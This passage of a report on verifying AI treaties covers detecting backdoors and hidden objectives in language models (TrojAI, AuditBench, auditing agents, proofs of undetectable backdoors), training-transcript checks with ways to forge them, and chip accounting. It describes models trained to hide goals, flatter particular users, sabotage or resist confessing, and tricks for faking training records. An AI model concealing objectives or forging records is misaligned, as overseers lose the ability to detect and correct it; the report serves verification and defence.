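Running the model worked better. Lelle added various phrases before the test prompts and looked for any that changed the answers unusually often. The threshold set on the 1.5-billion-weight model also worked on the larger one. Even when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, the test caught 83–87% of the backdoored models in the original group with no false alarms. It did worse on a second trigger made of common words, where one of its two measurements failed completely.

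IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, reached a similar conclusion after its TrojAI programme, which ran for several years from 2020. The programme paid research teams to find backdoors, or Trojans, in models that its testers had prepared. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that analysing weights was fast and worked best on small models when the teams had reference models to compare with. It was much less effective on large, complex models. The other main approach, trigger inversion, searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially on larger models.

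Neither approach solved the problem for large language models. Reese and colleagues call the traditional detection methods obsolete for these models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Khilar's method could identify a trigger word such as "ledger" but not a trigger topic.

TrojAI also found that ordinary models develop triggers by accident. A model that has nearly always seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. A working trigger therefore does not prove that anyone planted it. Inspectors with a reference checkpoint could test the trigger on that checkpoint too. If it worked on both models, the later fine-tuning did not create it.

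A party that accepts a finding might offer to train the backdoor away, but Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. In Khilar's experiments, another round of training on clean data left the backdoor working 99% of the time. If the inspectors hold a reference checkpoint from before the violation, requiring the party to revert to it would be safer.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

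Inspectors can also subtract the original model's internal activity from the fine-tuned model's. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through models from before and after fine-tuning. They recorded the activity in a middle layer on the first five tokens of each sample, then averaged the differences between the two models.

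They interpreted this average difference in two ways. First, they converted it into the tokens it most resembled, which included "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. Second, they added an amplified version of it to the model's activity while the model wrote. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on sequences of numbers, so an inspector reading its training data would have found no mention of cats. When the researchers amplified the difference and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about cat coffee.

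The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. An AI agent based on GPT-5 received the two kinds of results and could send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent without these results did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The details were harder to identify. The agent with the results earned one of the top two grades for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

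The reference checkpoint need not come from immediately before the secret fine-tune. For ten of the models, Minder and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned version with the base model, from before its developer trained it to chat. The agent did about as well, even though the difference between the two models now included the chat training too.

However, these traces seem to come from training on a single narrow subject. Every example pushed the model towards the same idea, so it learned to keep that idea active all the time. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces, and when half the training text was unrelated, no agent could reliably identify even the general subject. The mixing sometimes also made the model learn the intended lesson less well. Broad training, such as the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, left few traces or none.

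Developers often mix their fine-tuning data to preserve a model's other abilities, so a party might do this even if it had nothing to hide. The 91% success rate therefore applies to a careless or hurried fine-tune, and failing to find traces is little evidence that a broader one didn't happen.

### Anthropic's auditing game

Some concealed training gives a model a hidden objective, which is a goal the model pursues without revealing it. The objective can influence behaviour in many situations, so there may be no trigger word to find.

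In 2025 Anthropic tested whether people could find a hidden objective in a language model. Its researchers trained the model to exploit flaws in the way its answers were scored, and then trained it further to conceal this. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

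This result is encouraging for inspectors, but three successes among four teams are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between 19% and 99%. Four teams are also too few to show how much the weights contributed, as opposed to the training data, skill or luck. No one can repeat the exercise with the same people, because they now know the answer.

Anthropic's researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that one agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each test model, found seven of the ten planted behaviours. Agents also found the hidden goal of the model from the original game.

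Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) also tested benign models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But the sabotage models had no training in concealment, unlike the model in the auditing game, and two benign models are too few to establish the method's false alarm rate.

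### AuditBench and the value of access

AuditBench measures what different kinds of access contribute. It consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours between them. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests when discussing policy, the sort of secret loyalty that might worry another government. Sheshadri and colleagues taught each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one stronger than the other. This gave four models for each behaviour.

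The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if at least one guess was right. The table shows the average success rate for some of the tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
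|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for the agent to use. Without those prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent often used them badly or not at all.

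Tools for reading or changing a model's internal activity raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models. They made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confessing. Some tools also produced false leads. For instance, when the researchers pushed models to be more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

Inspectors may still need the weights despite these results, because an owner who offers only a chat window can prevent them from using any of the three best techniques. One of these techniques, having the model write the user's side of a conversation, was the only tool that reliably exposed a model that gave purely positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The model invented users who worked at Anthropic.

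None of the tools compared the suspect model with the original Llama, so AuditBench does not measure the benefit of a reference checkpoint. Its success rates also can't be turned into likelihood ratios, because all 56 models had a hidden behavior and the agent's task was to identify it. An inspector allowed ten guesses about a model with no hidden behavior would probably come up with something that sounded suspicious.

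How the researchers trained the models affected the agent's success more than most tools did. Across all tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that deliberately implanted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually in training, for much the same reason that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces.

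### A proof that some backdoors stay hidden

Better tools might improve all of these results, but there are backdoors that no practical tool could find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two kinds of access.

A malicious trainer can use a digital signature to hide a backdoor in any model from inspectors who can only send it inputs and see its answers. Anyone without the trainer's secret key has no practical way to produce an input that triggers the backdoor. This is a strong argument for giving inspectors the weights.

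The second result is that no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from an honest one noticeably better than chance, even if inspectors have the weights, the design and the training data. A test that flagged 5% of honest models would also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones, so the likelihood ratio would be very close to 1.

This second proof depends on three assumptions:

- The model uses random features, a method in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training works with whatever that layer produces. Large language models do not learn this way.
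- The trainer controls the random numbers. He draws them from a distribution with a secret pattern that looks like ordinary randomness to everyone else.
- Certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a reasonable time. Khilar names them as continuous learning with errors for one type of network and sparse principal component analysis for another. In both, the task is roughly to find a faint pattern hidden in high-dimensional noise. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard.

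*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended this kind of result to a large class of deeper networks. A clean result from every known test could therefore never prove that a model has no backdoor, although Khilar's 14 successes show that some backdoors in language models are easy to find.

Backdoors that an attacker installs through doctored training examples are a partial exception. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that these can't have the same mathematical protection, because the trigger must be easy enough to learn from examples through ordinary training. Someone with the weights and suitable examples should therefore be able to reconstruct it. This is more reassuring for a company worried that outsiders have tampered with its data than for treaty inspectors, because a government that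 trains its own model can also choose the random numbers or edit the weights directly.

A treaty could make this harder by having both sides jointly generate the random numbers for a declared training run. Inspectors would then need to confirm that the party had used those numbers, which they could not do from the finished weights alone. To check for later changes, they could compare the weights bit for bit with a trusted reference checkpoint. This would reveal even an otherwise undetectable backdoor, because adding one changes the numbers in the file.

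### Interpretability tools at the end of 2026

To learn what an unexplained change does, inspectors would need interpretability tools, which are meant to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. The field's largest groups have become less ambitious about this. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) described a shift by Google DeepMind's team from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to solving specific problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

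*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the more promising tools, which translates a model's internal activity into English. Two copies of the model are trained together. The first describes a piece of the original model's activity in words, and the second tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. Training rewards both copies more when the reconstruction is closer to the original.

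AI agents with this tool beat agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without the model's training data. That would help in a treaty dispute, because a party that had secretly fine-tuned a model would be unlikely to hand over the data. But the tool's training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, and useful descriptions are not always true. The researchers checked important findings with other methods, and inspectors would have to do the same.

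Such tools may become more necessary as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. The conversational techniques that did best in AuditBench could therefore miss more in future, and reading internal activity would become more important.

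Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its own models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. Treaty inspectors would also have to build them for an unfamiliar model, without help from the people who trained it.

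## Logs, declarations and hardware records compared with weights

A training transcript, the full record of a training run, would supply most of what a weights file leaves out. It contains the code, the settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints saved along the way. But a developer could fake a transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a way to detect a fake without repeating the whole run.

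Two reports on verifying AI treaties rely on this idea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, uses it to check that a developer did the training it declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) uses it to help show that a data centre's chips were too busy with declared work to have trained anything else.

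### Fixing the starting weights and the data order

The crudest fake transcript declares that the finished weights were the random starting weights, so that no training was necessary. A more careful forger could choose starting weights close to the finished ones, or write artificial texts that push the weights towards them. These tricks depend on being free to choose the starting weights or the order of the data. Choi and colleagues remove that freedom:

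1. Before training, the developer hashes every item in the dataset, adds a random number r, and hashes the result to get a seed: s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₙ), r).
2. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data.
3. The developer trains the model and saves checkpoints at regular intervals. The training between two checkpoints is a segment.
4. The inspector receives the transcript, recomputes the seed, and checks the starting weights and data order against it. She also checks that the last checkpoint matches the sealed model.
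5. She runs inexpensive tests on every segment, then re-runs the suspicious ones and a random sample of the rest.

Changing one comma in one document produces a different seed, and therefore different starting weights and a completely different data order. If a developer later removed a forbidden document from the record, the record would no longer match the checkpoints. A forger looking for a false dataset that did match could do little better than guess.

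The re-run in the last step will not match the record exactly, because chips working in parallel round numbers slightly differently each time. The inspector therefore compares the mismatch with the distance the weights moved:

error = |Ŵ − W₂| / ½(|Ŵ − W₁| + |W₂ − W₁|)

W₁ and W₂ are the recorded checkpoints at the start and end of the segment, and Ŵ is the result of the re-run. Suppose the weights moved a distance of 10 in both the record and the re-run. If the two results are 0.1 apart, the error is 1%, which could be rounding. If they are 4 apart, the error is 40%, and the developer probably did something undeclared in that segment. Inspectors could set the error threshold by re-running honest segments several times.

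### How many segments to re-run

Suppose a transcript has 100 segments, of which five are false, and an inspector re-runs 20 at random. If a re-run always exposes a false segment, the chance that she misses all five is

80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32

She therefore has a 68% chance of catching at least one. To reach 95%, she would need to re-run 45 segments.

Re-running a fifth of a large training run takes a lot of compute. For Solar Open 2, an Upstage model that took 2 million chip-hours to train, it would take about 400,000 chip-hours. Dividing the run into shorter segments reduces the compute needed, because the chance of detection depends mainly on how many segments the inspector checks and what share of all segments are false. If the same run had 10,000 segments and 500 were false, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false one and take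 about 12,000 chip-hours.

The drawback is storage, since 10,000 checkpoints of Solar Open 2 would fill 5 petabytes at two bytes per weight. *SciCheck* (November 2026), a proposal for verifying scientists' training runs, avoids keeping them all. After each pass through the data, the scientist combines the checkpoints' hashes into one hash and records it on a public ledger. A random number then selects which segments of the run to check, and the scientist deletes the checkpoints not needed for those checks. The number must be generated after the hash is recorded, because a cheat who knew the selection in advance could train honestly on those segments alone. Language models often see most of their data only once, so a treaty would need to require selections more than once per pass.

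Random checks work best against cheating that affects many segments. If a party put all its forbidden training into one segment out of 10,000, 59 checks would have a 0.6% chance of finding it. This is why Choi and colleagues also want a test that inspectors can practically run on every segment.

### A model's memory of its latest data

Their test uses the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just trained on. They measure this as

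memory = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training text

The held-out text is part of the dataset, selected using the seed and set aside before training. If the loss is 3.20 on held-out text and 3.15 on text from the latest segment, the model's memorization of that segment is the difference, 0.05. Memorization of a segment should be about zero before the model trains on it. It jumps at the next checkpoint and then gradually fades.

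An inspector can take 1% of the texts from each segment and check that the model's memorization of them peaks at the right checkpoint. This requires running the model but not training it. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any re-running of the training.

The same measurements put an upper bound on how much of the declared data the developer could have skipped. The inspector finds the 10% of held-out texts whose memory scores rose least, then checks what share of the declared training texts had scores that rose as little. If the developer had skipped the whole segment, that share should be about 10%. If it is only 1%, the developer skipped at most about a tenth of the segment.

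Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-weight version of GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens, saved 18 checkpoints, and then tried to defeat their own tests.

| Attack | What the forger does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of the data from before the join |
| Interpolation | Hides that jump by blending checkpoints | No memory peak at the blended checkpoints |
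| Skipping data | Trains on less than it declares | Too many declared texts that the model had no memory of |
| Adding data | Also trains on undeclared texts | An unusually large change in the weights, and a failed re-run |

The memory test cannot detect added data, because the inspector does not have the undeclared texts and so cannot measure the model's memory of them. Re-running did detect added data, even when the only addition was 5% computer code in a single segment.

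Choi and colleagues also tested public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models. Near the end of training, the memory effect was faint in the version with 70 million weights but still clear in the version with 1 billion. This suggests the effect may also be clear in larger models, though Solar Open 2 has 250 times as many weights as the largest model they tested.

### What a valid transcript can still hide

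A transcript that passes every test is good evidence about most of the training data but poor evidence about small additions. Choi and colleagues say that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or copyright violations. The 25 doctored examples in Lelle's backdoor experiment would probably go unnoticed in a long training run, and a single virus protocol might too. Inspectors would still have to look for these in the weights, where they might find a memorised passage or a working trigger.

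The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training, so the developer cannot hash that data in advance.

Baker and colleagues point out that a forger could also tamper with the code. A program might appear to train the model while copying finished weights that the forger had hidden in the data file. A re-run would then reproduce the record perfectly. Inspectors could defend against this by calculating some of the weight changes with their own software and checking that the developer's code has the normal structure of a training program.

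These defences are rules of thumb, and nobody has proved that they stop every forgery. Cryptographic proofs of training would give a stronger guarantee, but *OVIG* (2026), a paper on another method based on replaying training, judges them still too costly and difficult for routine use on large models.

### Six kinds of record

Inspectors could also draw on records that cover a whole data centre instead of one model.

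| Record | Who makes it | What it shows | What it covers | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The accused party | What the party claims to have trained, and how | Whatever the party reports | Usable now |
| Operator's logs and checkpoints | The accused party | How one model got its weights | One training run | Tests work on small models |
| Chip counts and chip-hours | Owners, with inspectors checking | The most compute the chips could have supplied | Chips that inspectors know about | Counting is possible now; checking use is harder |
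| Power readings | Sensors that both sides have vetted | When chips were working and roughly how hard | Chips with sensors | Needs research on interpreting the readings |
| Network recordings | Devices that both sides have vetted | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Connections with a device attached | Needs new devices and analysis |
| Signed memory snapshots | The chips | Which weights a chip held at a given moment | Chips with intact security | Needs more secure chips |

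A hash or signature protects a record from later changes, but the record may have been false from the start. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore proposes auditing fine-tuning with two separate checks. Hashes confirm that nobody has altered the stored files, and repeating selected calculations inside secure hardware shows whether those calculations were done correctly.

**Chip-hours** can show whether a party had time for undeclared training. In one method Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors calculate how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken on efficient software and compare that with the total. An honest developer with slow software, as Upstage may have been with Solar Open 2, would appear to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers make their software faster, perhaps with compensation.

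A party with a secret run also has a reason to exaggerate its declared work, because the excess would account for the chip-hours spent on the secret run. It could claim to have run the same job twice, or add pointless calculations to its code. The test for skipped data is useful here because it can help show that a party trained less than it declared.

**Power readings** show that a chip was busy, but it is harder to work out how many useful operations it performed. Baker and colleagues report that AI chips can run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their peak speed, depending on the work and the software. Some training programs also repeat calculations to save memory, which uses power without adding to the model's training compute. Inspectors could instead compare power use over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, but a party might learn to imitate that pattern.

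**Network recordings** contain more detail but far too much data to keep. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so inspectors would have to store random samples. Nobody has worked out how to confirm from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Encryption between the chips would also make the recordings unreadable unless the owner shared the keys.

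**Signed memory snapshots**, which Shavit described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), are the hardware record most closely tied to weights. A chip's built-in software would occasionally hash the weights in its memory and store the result. An inspector who later examined the chip would ask its owner for a training transcript containing weights with that hash. If a secret run had left snapshots on 5% of the chips, checking 59 chips at random would give a 95% chance of finding one. The owner would have to explain the hash, but it would not reveal what the secret model could do.

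The inspected party would physically control the chips, which makes these snapshots hard to trust. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and a government could spend much more. They estimate that replacing 4 million data-centre chips would cost $120 billion.

A separate secure processor attached to each existing chip might avoid that expense. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought developers could design and test one version in under two years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rated such processors as needing research and development, and gave the same rating to checks of training transcripts.

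### Are records weaker evidence than weights?

The accused party writes many of the records itself and can easily make a false declaration, so weights deserve more trust than a declaration with no supporting evidence. A training transcript is much harder to fake if the party gave outsiders a hash of each checkpoint during training and inspectors later re-ran segments they chose themselves. Upstage's one-day briefing did not allow such re-runs.

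Evidence from sealed weights also depends on records, because a matching hash does not show that the party ever used the deposited model.

Records are weaker evidence of a model's capabilities than its weights are. A complete list of the training data might help inspectors decide which abilities to test for, but they would have to run the model to find out whether it has them.

Chip records are usually stronger evidence than weights of how much compute a party used, because they can set an upper limit and weights cannot. Fifty Nvidia B200s running for 30 days at their full advertised speed in 16-bit arithmetic could perform about 3 × 10²³ operations. A party with only those chips and that much time could not have reached the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft treaty, however capable its model was.

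Records may also be the only evidence of a model that the party never deposited. Even without the weights, an inspector may notice an unexplained snapshot, a missing server or a month of unexplained power use.

### Matching the deposited weights to the model in use

To check whether a party used the deposited model, inspectors could take prompts and answers recorded while the party's system was running, run the same prompts through the unsealed weights, and compare the answers.

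A language model normally picks each token at random, favoring likelier ones, so even the right model may give a different answer the second time. *DiFR* (2025) deals with this by having the operator and the inspector use the same random seed, so the right model should pick nearly the same tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that one such method could distinguish a model from a copy rounded to 4 bits per weight almost perfectly after 300 tokens.

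Inspectors could also run the recorded text through the deposited model and compare its internal activity with the activity the operator recorded. But a match would show only that the text is consistent with the deposited weights, because the operator could have generated the text with another model and run it through the deposited one afterwards.

Inspectors should not demand identical answers, even when runs use the same seed. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), repeated runs of a fixed model on a fixed input matched token for token in 16 of 20 cases. Inspectors who treated every mismatch as cheating would have accused an honest operator four times. Baker and colleagues believe operators could remove this variation with little overhead when a model is answering questions, though training is harder to control.

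Compressed models cause another difficulty. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that in one test, honest conversions of the same original weights produced three different compressed files, depending on the software build, and none matched the file the developer had published. A party that uses a compressed model should therefore deposit the original weights, the compressed file and a record of the software that made it.

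*Seal, Then Sample* offers cryptographic proofs as an alternative. The operator proves that a registered model produced a particular answer, and an inspector can check the proof in 46 seconds on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights. But proving one Llama-2-70B inference took about 13.9 hours, so the method would suit a few disputed answers better than a day's traffic.

All of these methods fail if the operator can choose which answers to hand over, because it could select only those that came from the deposited model. A 2026 proposal based on a draft by Naci Cankaya addresses this by recording everything that leaves the data centre:

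1. A passive optical splitter copies the outgoing data to a computer that belongs to the inspecting side.
2. That computer hashes the data and sends out only the signed hashes. The operator checks each one first, to make sure that no secrets leave with it.
3. The inspecting side later picks hashes to audit. The operator must supply the original prompt and the model's weights to a sealed room inside the data centre.
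4. Computers belonging to each side repeat the calculation there, and only a signed verdict leaves the room.

If n random audits find no violation, the inspecting side can be 95% confident that less than about 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules. Three hundred clean audits give a limit of 1%, and 10,000 give 0.03%. These limits assume that an audit never misses a violation in the traffic it checks. Because the limit is a share of traffic, a service that gives a billion answers a day could still send out nearly 10 million forbidden ones daily after 300 clean audits.

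The design is still a proposal, and much of the engineering is unfinished. It requires a repeated calculation to give exactly the same hash, and the four mismatches in *Seal, Then Sample* show that this doesn't always happen. The design also suits answering questions better than training. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange data, so auditing one stretch could require the whole data centre to repeat it. A training run whose weights stayed inside the building might also send out nothing for the splitter to copy.

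### Accounting for every chip

If a party's answers match the deposited weights, that shows the party used that model, but not that it trained no others. Choi and colleagues make the same point about transcripts, which they compare to inspections of declared nuclear launchers under the New START treaty.

To rule out a second model, inspectors would need to know about all the relevant chips and what they were doing:

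unexplained chip-hours = (chips × hours) − idle hours − hours of verified work

Transcripts and deposited weights help with the last term, because if inspectors have confirmed how the party trained a model, they can subtract the chip-hours the training took. The chip accounts also make transcripts more trustworthy, because a party with few spare chip-hours has little computing power to forge one.

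Enforcing MIRI's limit would require extremely accurate accounting. Performing 10²⁴ operations would take about 310,000 chip-hours on B200s running at 40% of peak speed. A party with 100,000 of these chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so the forbidden run would use only 0.035% of them, and power readings are unlikely to be that precise.

Baker and colleagues aim to detect much larger violations, involving thousands of chips for several months. A secret run on 5,000 B200s for 90 days would take 1.2% of the same party's annual chip-hours, which is more realistic to detect. But the run would use about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 35 times MIRI's limit. A treaty with a low limit might therefore need a different approach, such as making most chips unable to take part in a large run. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of, for example, 128 chips. Each group could still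 run models that answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together efficiently.

Inspectors can track where chips are more easily than what they do. About 143 B200s could perform the forbidden run in 90 days. If that many were missing from a declared stock of 100,000, inspectors who looked for 2,100 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of discovering that at least one was missing. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could begin counting chips immediately if governments gave them access to data centres. The inspectors would have to choose the chips at short notice, so that the owner could not bring missing ones back in time.

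Such a count would miss chips that were never listed. Inspectors would have to trace chips from the factory, and they might never fully account for those sold before the treaty. Baker and colleagues therefore also propose relying on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, any of whom might have reported a violation, but a secret run on 143 chips could involve far fewer people.
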